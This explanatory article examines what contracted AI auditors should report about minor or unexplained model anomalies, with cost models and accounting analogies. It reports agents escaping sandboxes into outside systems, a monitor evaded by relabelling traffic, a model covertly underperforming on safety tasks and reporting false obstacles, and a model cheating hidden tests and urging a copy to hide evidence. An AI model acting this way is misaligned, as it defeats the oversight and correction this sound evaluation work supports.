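# What contracted AI auditors must report: minor and unexplained anomalies in model behaviour

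## Who AI auditors are and what they may find

AI auditors, or evaluators, are organisations outside an AI company that test the company's models or examine its safety practices. A contracted auditor does this under an agreement with the model's developer. The agreement usually gives the auditor something ordinary customers cannot get, such as an unreleased model, a version without safety filters, internal records or time with staff. The auditor may or may not charge a fee. The field is small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the head of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, put the number of such organisations at a few dozen worldwide. They include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology.

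An auditor who runs a model through hundreds of tasks will see behaviour they did not expect. Some of it looks trivial, and some is still unexplained when the audit ends. Whether the auditor must report it is largely unsettled. Evaluators told NPR that no common standard governs what their reports include or leave out, though several organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum working conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group.

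### What a developer buys

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, writes that an outside assessment can confirm a safety claim, add a method independent of the company's own, and supply expertise the company lacks.

AI companies usually hire auditors to run a short test of a nearly finished model. The auditor reaches the model through an API, the same kind of connection that customers' software uses, and never sees the company's internal systems. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio cut down its assessment to fit but then got only four, NPR reports. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

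Embedded auditors get much more access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes embedded work as employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually inside its offices. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves). One flaw was that the monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and hid it from the monitor. A tester with only API access would have had little chance of finding this flaw.

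METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, did a second such job at OpenAI in July and August, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had planned to spend two days on site, but the work took six after OpenAI agreed to further visits to clear up open questions. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed embedded evaluation agreements with four organisations in November 2026.

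### Four levels of assurance

A reader of an audit report needs to know how thoroughly the auditor investigated. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) proposed a scale for this. In a frontier AI audit, as the paper defines it, outsiders with "deep, secure access to non-public information" rigorously check whether what a developer says about safety and security is true, and whether its models and the way it works meet the standards that apply. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Few engagements meet that definition. The paper says that such auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although it counts METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the scale's lowest level.

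The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The costs are the paper's own loose estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it cannot detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of one system, a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
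| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to model internals, samples of training and testing logs, past incidents, staff interviews | Negligence; favourable results picked from a larger set; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major training runs that the company did not disclose | Deception sophisticated enough to compromise the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
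| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

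The levels grade confidence in a conclusion but don't specify which observations the auditor must report. The paper's sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that a three-week evaluation through an API found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion could be true even if the evaluation also produced forty strange test runs.

The assurance level affects how many strange runs remain unexplained. At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and has no training logs to trace odd behaviour to its origin. At AAL-2 the auditor has samples of the logs and a record of earlier incidents. The cheap, short engagements that developers mostly buy therefore probably leave the most anomalies unexplained.

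### One engagement from start to finish

An audit begins with the auditor and the company agreeing on what the auditor will examine, which they now mostly do in one-off, confidential contracts. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see results, so that they cannot tailor their explanation to the data afterwards. They also want auditors to be free to change the scope midway, because important issues may only show up once the work has begun, and because a narrow scope lets a company technically keep a promise while critical risks go unexamined. That freedom matters most for anomalies, since no plan written in advance covers them.

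SecureBio asks for snapshots (saved versions of the model) as close as possible to what the public will get, and for versions without safety filters, to see what the model could do if the safeguards failed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds that auditors typically work with limited access, technical information and time, and that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. An auditor that finds something odd may need more access than it first asked for, so Charnock and colleagues recommend that the agreement include a procedure for requesting it.

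The auditor now runs the tests. Some are fixed sets of scored tasks. Others are red-teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave by any means they can think of. Every run leaves a transcript, the stored record of what the model wrote and did, and anomalies show up in the transcripts much more than in the scores. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, a British government document, requires people who build such tests to check the logs by hand for connection errors, broken tools and other faults that could make a model do worse than it should. Hand-checking does not scale, though, and some anomalies are never seen. METR and Redwood had so much material to analyse at OpenAI that they had to delegate much of the work to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

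Next the auditor drafts the report and chooses what to include. Charnock and colleagues expect pressure, especially in short summary reports, to leave out a near miss because it did no harm, even if it exposed an important weakness. The developer then reviews the draft and can correct factual errors and identify confidential material to be removed before publication. SecureBio does not let developers remove a result because it is unfavourable. Brundage and colleagues want the company's objections kept on file and, where appropriate, included in the final record.

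An auditor's findings may appear in a full report on its own website, in a few lines of the system card (the document a developer issues with a new model), or nowhere. Brundage and colleagues found that some system cards mention outside evaluators only in the abstract and that developers sometimes do not name them.

An observation can be lost at any of these steps, but the draft deserves particular attention because anything the auditor leaves out of it never reaches the company's review. The developer does not learn of it either, unless the auditor has raised it separately.

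### Where anomalies come from

An anomaly is an observation that departs from what the auditor expected of the model, the test environment or the measurement.

Sometimes the model does something nobody asked for. Charnock and colleagues cite research which found that OpenAI's o3 model began to remark more often, in its written reasoning, that it might be in a test. The rate rose from 2% to over 20% during one stretch of training. In a single transcript, such a remark looks like a stray aside.

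Sometimes the fault is in the test environment, where a connection that should be closed is open. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes one such case, in which Claude models reached the internet from cybersecurity tests that should have been isolated from it.

Sometimes the measurement is wrong because the model has seen the questions before, so its score rises without any gain in capability. To catch this, SecureBio keeps a holdout set, a group of tasks that it shares with no one, and compares the model's results on those tasks with its results on the others. A large gap suggests that some of the other tasks have leaked.

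Anomalies with different causes can look identical from the outside. Suppose a model passed a set of laboratory questions last month and a newer version fails them today. A search tool may have stopped working, the program that marks the answers may be rejecting a new format, or the model may be sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The score is the same in each case, so auditors can identify the cause only by investigating further.

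### Minor is not the same as unexplained

An anomaly is minor if the auditor judges that it has no significant consequence. It is unexplained if the auditor has not established its cause. These are separate properties, though people confuse them, perhaps because small things often go unexplained. The examples in this table are invented.

| | Cause established | Cause not established |
|---|---|---|
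| **Minor** | Three runs fail because a tool timed out. The auditor repeats them and they pass. | In one run out of 200, an agent lists the files in a folder that has nothing to do with its task, then carries on. Repeat runs do not show it again. |
| **Significant** | An agent reaches the internet because someone left a firewall rule open. | The score on a test of dangerous biology knowledge doubles between two snapshots, and nobody can say why. |

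The two cases in the bottom row are comparatively easy, because any sensible rule would have the auditor report them for their seriousness alone. The timed-out tool is also easy, since the reader loses almost nothing if the auditor leaves it out.

The folder is the hard case. The auditor calls it minor because nothing came of it in this run. The agent may have a harmless habit of looking around, or it may have been searching for the answers to the test in an environment that had none. If it was searching for answers, the same behaviour could do real damage elsewhere, and "minor" would be the wrong description of the model's tendency. The auditor doesn't know the cause, so it can't properly judge the consequence.

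However, a long series of runs may produce dozens of such oddities, most of them probably noise, and an auditor with four days cannot investigate them all. The difficulty is therefore in setting the reporting threshold, the rule for which observations the auditor must report and which it may leave out. If the threshold depends on severity, the folder falls below it. If the auditor must instead report whatever it cannot explain, it will report the folder along with a lot of junk. In either case, the auditor applies the rule to observations that perhaps no one else has looked at.

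### Whom the auditor can tell, and whether it must

A report to the developer may go only to the team that arranged the test, or it may go higher. Charnock and colleagues propose that findings also go to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and that serious or unresolved ones go to the board or another oversight body. METR's published account of its work at Anthropic describes no such route for use if Anthropic declined to fix a problem.

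All of these people are inside the company or govern it. A report beyond the developer goes to a regulator, a third party whose systems the model touched, another developer whose models may have the same fault, or the public. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the public a summary that the auditor attests is fair. The full report sets out the scope and any exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning, the recommendations and the supporting documentation. An unexplained oddity could be included among the reservations, but an auditor who thinks it minor may well have no reservation to state.

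An auditor may be required, allowed or forbidden to disclose a finding, depending on the recipient. One contract can require the auditor to tell the developer within a day, allow it to publish after review and prohibit it from telling competitors. A duty to inform a regulator is little use to an auditor whose confidentiality agreement forbids it, unless the law overrides the agreement. An auditor that is allowed to disclose a finding may still choose not to. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work.

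METR's early pilots covered Claude and GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in March 2023. METR later asked people not to describe that work as auditing, because it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation and there was no formal expectation that its results would inform the decision to release. A non-disclosure agreement covered all of the work, and METR had no "right or responsibility" to disclose its findings to anyone outside the labs.

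METR has since had much wider permission to publish than it had for GPT-4. In November 2026 it published a study of the pace of AI development at Anthropic that drew on internal data and staff interviews, though an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that the company had redacted "a lot" of it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But even wide permission to publish doesn't require an auditor to report the folder.

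## Why report something that seems insignificant

An auditor who sees an agent list the files in an unrelated folder can report it in a few minutes. Someone at the developer might then spend a day finding out why it happened, and would very probably find nothing. The case for a duty to report rests on the small chance that they find a serious problem. It is strongest for reports to the developer, who has the means to investigate. Reporting to anyone else usually has greater downsides and needs its own justification.

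### When a report is worth its cost

Call p the chance that an anomaly comes from a serious fault, L the loss that finding the fault now would avoid, and c the cost of reviewing the report. The auditor should report if

p × L > c

Suppose c is $2,000, a day or two of an engineer's time, and L is $5 million. The break-even p is $2,000 ÷ $5,000,000, or 0.04% (one in 2,500). An auditor who is 99.9% sure that the folder listing was harmless should still report it, because a 0.1% chance of avoiding a $5 million loss is worth $5,000, which is more than the $2,000 cost.

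The break-even probability is much lower than the word "minor" suggests. Auditors who call an anomaly minor probably mean that they would be surprised if it mattered. Most people would be surprised by something with a 5% chance of happening, and 5% is 125 times the break-even probability.

The formula leaves a lot out. L covers only the loss this report would prevent, so it is zero if the developer already knows about the fault. If a review would find the fault only one time in ten, the break-even probability rises to 0.4%. A large enough L also makes any anomaly reportable. If L is $5 billion, the break-even probability is one in 2.5 million, and even a tool timeout might qualify.

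The formula also doesn't supply p, which is hard to estimate when nobody knows the cause. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She concludes that evidence about risk should be open to others, so that they don't have to rely on opaque judgment. She is writing about what companies tell the public, but her point also applies to an auditor who privately decides that an oddity is minor. That auditor can use the formula to work out how sure they would need to be before leaving something out, but they can't use it to sort forty oddities without some idea of how often each kind turns out to matter.

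### What one engagement cannot show

An auditor usually judges an anomaly from a small part of the evidence. When METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the reviewers worked only from the company's internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the review as relatively lightweight. A reviewer in that position who notices two figures that don't quite fit has no data to check them against, though someone at Anthropic could perhaps settle the matter in ten minutes.

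A recent case at OpenAI shows how small oddities can add up. Researchers there noticed that on safety and alignment tasks, GPT-6 Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour. The researchers then tested Astra on pairs of matched coding tasks, presenting one task in each pair as safety research and the other as capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety versions and about 16% on the capabilities versions, according to the OpenAI post that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Adding an instruction to be careful widened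 the gap by half.

Any one of those sessions, taken alone, looks like ordinary poor performance. An outside evaluator with four days and API access would reasonably have called it minor. It took many sessions and a controlled comparison to show a pattern, and the cause is still unknown. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks the model may find such tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them outright.

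OpenAI's own staff made the discovery, so the case is better evidence for collecting small oddities than for requiring outsiders to report them. Still, outsiders run different tests and may see things that staff don't, and a developer can do more with those observations than they can. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that when the company identifies a way in which a model fails, it often turns it into a fixed test and tracks the results across later models. OpenAI also counts signs of misalignment during training to see when a behaviour first appears. If an evaluator never mentions the folder, the developer loses the chance to do either.

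### Adding up small observations

The developer can also combine reports from several evaluators. Suppose, for illustration, that harmless glitches produce an average of 0.5 odd events per evaluation, that a real fault raises the average to 1.5, and that the chance of a fault before any testing is 1%. Assume also that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events.

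An evaluator who sees k events should multiply the odds of a fault by

(1.5 ÷ 0.5)^k × e^−(1.5 − 0.5) = 3^k × 0.37

For two events the multiplier is about 3.3. The prior odds of 1 to 99 become 3.3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. If five independent evaluators each see two events, the developer can apply the multiplier five times, for a combined multiplier of about 398. The odds become 398 to 99, a probability of about 80%.

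Each of the five evaluators had only weak evidence. Even so, a 3% chance of a fault is about 80 times the break-even point of 0.04%, so on these figures the first evaluator should report without waiting for the others. Pooling the reports matters more for deciding what the developer does next. A 3% chance justifies looking at the transcripts, while an 80% chance might justify holding back a release.

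The 80% depends on two assumptions that can easily fail, as the lower rows of this table show.

| What happened | Chance of a real fault |
|---|---|
| One evaluator saw two events | 3% |
| Five independent evaluators each saw two | 80% |
| Five saw two each, and five others saw none | 2.6% |
| Five saw two each, but there was a 5% prior chance that a flaw shared by all their tests would raise the counts just as a real fault would | 16% |

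The third row shows the problem with silence. Seeing no events is also evidence, because it cuts the odds of a fault to 0.37 of what they were. If the five evaluators who saw nothing stay silent, the developer hears only from the other five and concludes that a fault is likely, when the full record would put the chance at under 3%. The developer knows how many evaluations it arranged, but it can't tell whether a silent evaluator saw nothing, saw two events and thought them minor, or didn't look. Evaluators therefore have to report zeros too. People rarely do this unprompted, which is a reason to make reporting a duty instead of leaving it to the evaluator's discretion.

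The fourth row of the table shows the problem of shared flaws. Evaluators copy one another's tools and buy tests from the same suppliers, so five odd results may have one cause. In the table's example, the probability of a shared flaw ends up at about 80%, and the probability of a real fault at 16%.

In four separate incidents, Claude models reached the internet from tests that should have been isolated and gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the same partner had built all four tests and that a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Four reports of unexpected network traffic would therefore have been strong evidence of one problem with the partner's set-up, but weak evidence of four separate problems with the models. Anthropic would still have wanted all four reports because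 outsiders' systems were at risk, and a shared flaw is itself worth reporting.

Developers could pool more evidence by exchanging what they learn. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that a developer could revise its safety levels or scaling policy in response to risks that others have found. Such an exchange would bring in more evaluators, but it would also mean reporting outside the developer, which has drawbacks that the simple model leaves out.

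### The auditor's own threshold

So far the auditor has weighed everyone's gains and losses, but in practice it is mostly affected by its own. Let p be the probability that the anomaly is a real fault, k what the auditor loses by reporting it, and B what the auditor gains if it reports a fault that later proves real. A self-interested auditor reports if p × B > k.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that writing up an anomaly takes $500 of staff time and that an awkward report adds one percentage point to the chance of losing a repeat contract. If the contract is worth $300,000, the low end of what Brundage and colleagues estimate for the most limited kind of audit, the added expected loss is $3,000 and k is $3,500. If catching a real fault is worth $50,000 to the auditor in reputation, the break-even p is 7%, or 175 times the figure for everyone together. The five evaluators in the pooling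 example are each at 3%, so none would report, and the developer would never get to 80%.

Evaluators and journalists have mostly worried that auditors will hold back findings to avoid losing a contract. Experts told Reuters, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, that independence is a concern because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. This doesn't prove that Accenture would hold anything back, but a field experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that who chooses and pays an auditor affects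 how honestly it reports.

Removing the fee would only partly solve the problem. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Without the repeat contract, k in the example falls to $500, but the break-even is still 1%, 25 times too high. This gap remains because the auditor pays for the write-up while the developer and the public get nearly all of the benefit. An evaluator that needs the developer's goodwill to get access next time has a further reason to stay quiet, even if it is unpaid.

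An auditor's break-even can also be too low. An auditor that fears blame for a missed fault, and can report an anomaly for $50 by pasting a transcript into an email, might put B at $500,000. Its break-even is then 0.01%, a quarter of the right figure, and the developer pays to review reports that aren't worth the expense. Heavy penalties for failing to report would push auditors toward over-reporting.

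### Odd results that undermine the test

An anomaly can matter even if the model's behaviour is harmless, because it may mean that the test didn't measure what the auditor thought it did. METR (2026) encountered this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, but the model cheated. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

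The result depended on how METR scored those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research tasks, but it based this on other scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. An auditor who looked only at the final scores, or who noticed some strange submissions but thought them too trivial to mention, could have reported the largest figure in good faith.

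METR knew what the model had done, but an auditor that can't explain an anomaly doesn't know which row of such a table applies. It can still score the test with and without the odd runs, which takes little time, and report the anomaly if the conclusion changes. This is a better way to decide what to report than judging severity, because METR's runs could change the estimate by a factor of more than 20 without doing any harm.

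In February 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals of their own), declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, the model's evaluation awareness, meaning its recognition that it is being tested, was too high for Apollo to get meaningful results. Anthropic also investigated evaluation awareness for the model's system card. The essay argues that the failed outside assessment should have caused alarm but was treated as a procedural footnote.

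A rule based on severity would let an auditor ignore each passing remark a model makes about being in a test, but enough of these remarks leave the auditor unable to offer an assessment. It is unclear how many are too many. Apollo could not assess one model, yet three months later it assessed Meta's Muse Spark and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet observed. A developer or another evaluator would need the observations from both engagements to understand why Apollo could assess one model and not the other.

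A test can still be useful when the model shows signs of knowing it is being tested. OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved better when tested. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test still had some value. An auditor can't correct for awareness simply by lowering the score, but it can tell the developer how often the model mentioned being tested, and in which tasks.

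Reporting minor or unexplained anomalies matters most when the result is otherwise clean. As a post on Redwood Research's blog argues, a clean alignment test is good evidence only if the test reliably catches misaligned models. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned and the test never flags an aligned model. If the test catches 90% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it catches 20%, the chance falls only to about 8%. Anyone who reads "no evidence of misalignment" needs to know how reliably the test catches misaligned models, and unexplained anomalies are part of the evidence for judging that.

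### Known incidents and unseen ones

METR has proposed a method for assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems. The part on alignment uses known incidents as evidence about more serious ones that people haven't seen. METR would analyse a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how minor misbehaviour can inform judgements about more serious risks. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring picked up incidents that the company then shared. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. In one of the incidents OpenAI shared,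 the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence, which makes it less obvious that a few missing lines in a log are a storage error.

One weakness in this reasoning is that if many anomalies are reassuring and few are alarming, almost any count can support almost any conclusion. The correct reading depends on whether the developer trained the model in a way that rewards hiding misbehaviour, and METR says that an ordinary test before release can't establish this. Apollo raised the same question in a July 2026 paper. Visible misbehaviour is falling in frontier models, but the paper finds that the reinforcement learning developers use in production makes models seek reward more, so some models may only be getting better at doing what they think the grader wants.

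Records of small anomalies provide a baseline. Nobody can notice a suspicious drop in odd behaviour between two models unless someone recorded the odd behaviour of the first, and serious incidents alone would be too few to show a drop. Auditors also need these records to check the claims now put to them. For example, thezvi reports that one of the claims in Apollo's embedded work at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single genuine attempt would refute that claim, even if little came of it.

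### Too many reports

The arguments so far all favour reporting more, but the volume of reports is a problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents and found severe overselling, such as declaring an unfinished task done, in 1.8% of sessions. At that rate, an auditor who runs an agent 2,000 times would see about 36 severe cases of overselling, plus any mild ones. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more incidents like its four breaches. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for a second review by Claude. Anthropic found the same four incidents again and no others as bad. That is one incident for roughly every 2.3 million flagged transcripts.

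An auditor can send more reports than people have time to review. Suppose a developer has 40 hours to review one auditor's reports and a proper review takes two hours, so it can review 20. The auditor sends 200 reports, two of which come from real faults, and marks them all as equally urgent. If the reviewers pick at random, each real fault has a 10% chance of being reviewed. If the auditor instead sends only the 20 reports it finds most worrying, and each real fault has a 60% chance of being among them, that chance rises to 60%. In this example, sending everything makes the developer less safe. Safety reporting in clinical trials suggests that such overload is a real danger.

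The break-even formula accounts for limited reviewer time if c, the cost of a report, includes the value of the work that the report displaces. When reviewers have spare time, a report costs $2,000. When they are fully booked with reports that each have a 1% chance of revealing a $5 million fault, each new report displaces a review with an expected value of $50,000. This raises the break-even probability from 0.04% to 1%.

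The auditor can instead send all 200 and mark 20 as urgent. The reviewers then spend their 40 hours on the same 20 and find the same 1.2 faults, while the other 180 stay in an anomaly log. Overload is therefore a reason against treating every anomaly as equally urgent, but it gives little reason to leave any out of the log, where an entry might cost $20. Even if there is only a 5% chance that someone uses the entry to catch the fault, the break-even probability is 0.008%, a fifth of the original figure.

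*After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (The Decoder) describes a similar division of labour, in which METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate only the most serious in depth. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents on two scales, overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended) and deceptiveness (what it did to avoid detection). The folder listing would score low on both, and an auditor could record those scores in a minute.

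A grading system will get some things wrong. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another Claude model score transcripts for sandbagging and for anything unusual or concerning. A researcher then checked every sampled transcript with any sandbagging score or a concern score of at least 3 out of 10, and found no explicit sandbagging. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that such a check could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never put into words. Astra's failures on safety tasks were of roughly this kind, and OpenAI's monitors missed them.

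Random checks of the low-priority entries wouldn't help much either. In the example above, checking two of the remaining 180 at random would find a leftover fault about 1% of the time. The log is worth keeping mainly because the developer can search it later, when a second evaluator reports the same behaviour or a researcher becomes suspicious.

### False alarms, small teams and chilled testing

At the break-even point, 2,499 out of 2,500 reports are false alarms, and reviewing all 2,500 costs $5 million, the same as the one real fault would have cost. A high rate of false alarms is therefore no argument against telling the developer, as long as the reviewers keep paying attention. But they may tire and start to miss faults. If they miss nine out of ten, the break-even point rises tenfold, to one real fault in 250 reports, as it did for any review that rarely finds the fault. This is another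 reason to separate the urgent reports from the rest.

A false alarm does more damage outside the developer, where it may delay a release or frighten customers. If it costs $200,000, the break-even is 4%, and auditors should do some investigation before reporting most unexplained anomalies externally. However, demanding too much justification first is also dangerous. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, evaluators currently have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish. An unexplained anomaly will nearly always fail that test, since nobody yet knows what it is evidence of.

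A more practical objection is that small evaluators lack the time. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, yet its chief executive says it has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Most evaluators have far less money. Two people with four working days have 64 hours. If they see forty oddities and spend an hour and a half investigating each, they have four hours left for the evaluation itself. Spending five minutes logging each would take less than three and a half hours in total. Small teams can therefore reasonably object to a duty to explain every anomaly, but their lack of time is a weak argument against a duty to record each one.

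The objection that a reporting duty would discourage testing is harder to answer. If each strange output triggers a formal process, testers have a reason to stick to the fixed tasks and avoid exploring unusual cases. Red-teaming makes this worse, since a carelessly worded duty would cover every successful attack, and OpenAI now uses AI agents to do some of that work. Defining an anomaly as behaviour the auditor did not expect removes part of the problem, because a jailbreak that works as planned is then reported as an ordinary test result.

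A duty to report minor anomalies may also discourage developers from commissioning thorough tests. According to a PulseAugur summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR has acknowledged that disclosure requirements could give companies an incentive not to discover risks. Marking an entry as low priority doesn't remove this incentive, because the entry still exists and could embarrass the developer later. A company that dislikes long logs can buy a shorter test with a narrower scope. Unlike the objection about overload, this one counts against the duty itself.

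It is uncertain how much auditors risk losing work by reporting minor anomalies. METR documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions in a May 2026 report, and helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack that summer. Reuters reports that by October, Anthropic had given six METR employees access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR evidently didn't lose its access because of unwelcome findings. But Anthropic was under heavy public pressure after its own incidents, and METR is unusually well known. A small firm with one client might lose its next contract if it reports a long list of oddities.

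## How other professions set the threshold

Small AI evaluators worry that a long list of oddities will annoy a client, and people in other professions have had the same worry. Accountants, drug-testing laboratories, doctors who run clinical trials and makers of nuclear parts all report to companies that pay them, and much of what they notice turns out to be harmless. They work under written rules about what to pass on, to whom and how soon.

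### Small errors in company accounts

A misstatement is a difference between what a company's accounts show and what the accounting rules require. It is material if a reasonable investor would probably care about it. The auditor's opinion covers only material misstatements, but the auditor can't ignore the smaller ones. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies. Its standard *AS 2810* requires the auditor to keep a running list of every misstatement it finds, apart from any that are "clearly trivial".

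"Clearly trivial" is a much stricter test than "not material". A clearly trivial error is of a smaller order of magnitude than a material one and has no consequence, alone or combined with others, whether judged by its size, nature or circumstances. An auditor who has any doubt that an error is clearly trivial adds it to the list.

A financial auditor may set a dollar amount below which errors count as clearly trivial, but it has to allow for small errors adding up and for errors nobody has found. Suppose $1 million is material for a company and the auditor ignores anything under $50,000. Thirty errors of $40,000 in the same direction would make the accounts wrong by $1.2 million, and the auditor would have recorded none of them. If the auditor thinks there could be up to 100 small errors, it has to set the amount below $10,000. An AI auditor that leaves out everything below some severity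 score has the same problem, because the right cut-off depends on how many more cases there might be.

Financial auditors consider more than size. A small illegal payment can be material if it might lead to a large liability, and a small deliberate misstatement by a senior manager may point to dishonesty elsewhere. The PCAOB also bars auditors from assuming that an error is an isolated case.

British auditors follow nearly the same rule under the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2016), which the Council adapted from an international standard. It covers in more detail what happens after an error goes on the list. The auditor tells management about every listed error and asks for corrections. If management refuses, the auditor has to find out why. The auditor then reports uncorrected errors to the people who oversee management, and asks management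 to state in writing whether it believes those errors are immaterial and to attach a summary of them. The auditor also records in its own file the amount below which it treated errors as trivial.

Under a rule like this, an AI developer would have to put in writing that it considered the folder listing harmless. The auditor would have to record the threshold it used for reporting, so a later reader could see what kinds of anomalies it had left out. Both steps take little effort and make it harder to claim afterwards that nobody made a decision.

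### Weak controls that have done no harm yet

Auditors of US listed companies also examine internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors in its accounts. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the severity of a weak control depends on what it could let through, not on whether a misstatement has occurred. Charnock and colleagues expect that AI reports will tend to do the opposite and omit near misses because they did no harm.

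The auditor reports the most serious weaknesses in writing to both management and the audit committee, a group of independent directors who oversee the audit. It reports less serious but still significant ones to the committee. It reports all the rest to management in writing and tells the committee it has done so. The committee then knows that a list of minor faults exists and can ask for it.

Two limits keep this work manageable. The auditor has to report only the minor weaknesses it knows about, and doesn't have to search for others. It also must not issue a report stating that it noted no minor weaknesses, because it hasn't looked hard enough to give that assurance.

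An evaluator that saw no odd events can report the zero, as the pooling example requires, without breaking the ban on "none noted" if it also reports how much it looked at. A developer can combine a count such as "We read 200 transcripts and found no unrelated file access" with other counts. "We noted no anomalies" gives an assurance that an evaluator with four days probably can't support.

### The escalation ladder for illegal acts

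Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, sets out what financial auditors must do when they find signs that a client has broken the law.

1. The auditor becomes aware of information indicating that an illegal act has or may have occurred. It must determine whether the act is likely to have happened and, if so, how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages. This applies even if the act seems too small to matter to the accounts.
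2. As soon as practicable, the auditor informs management and makes sure that the audit committee knows too. It can skip this step only if the act is clearly inconsequential.
3. The auditor reports to the full board if it concludes that the act has a material effect, that management and the board have failed to put it right, and that this failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation.
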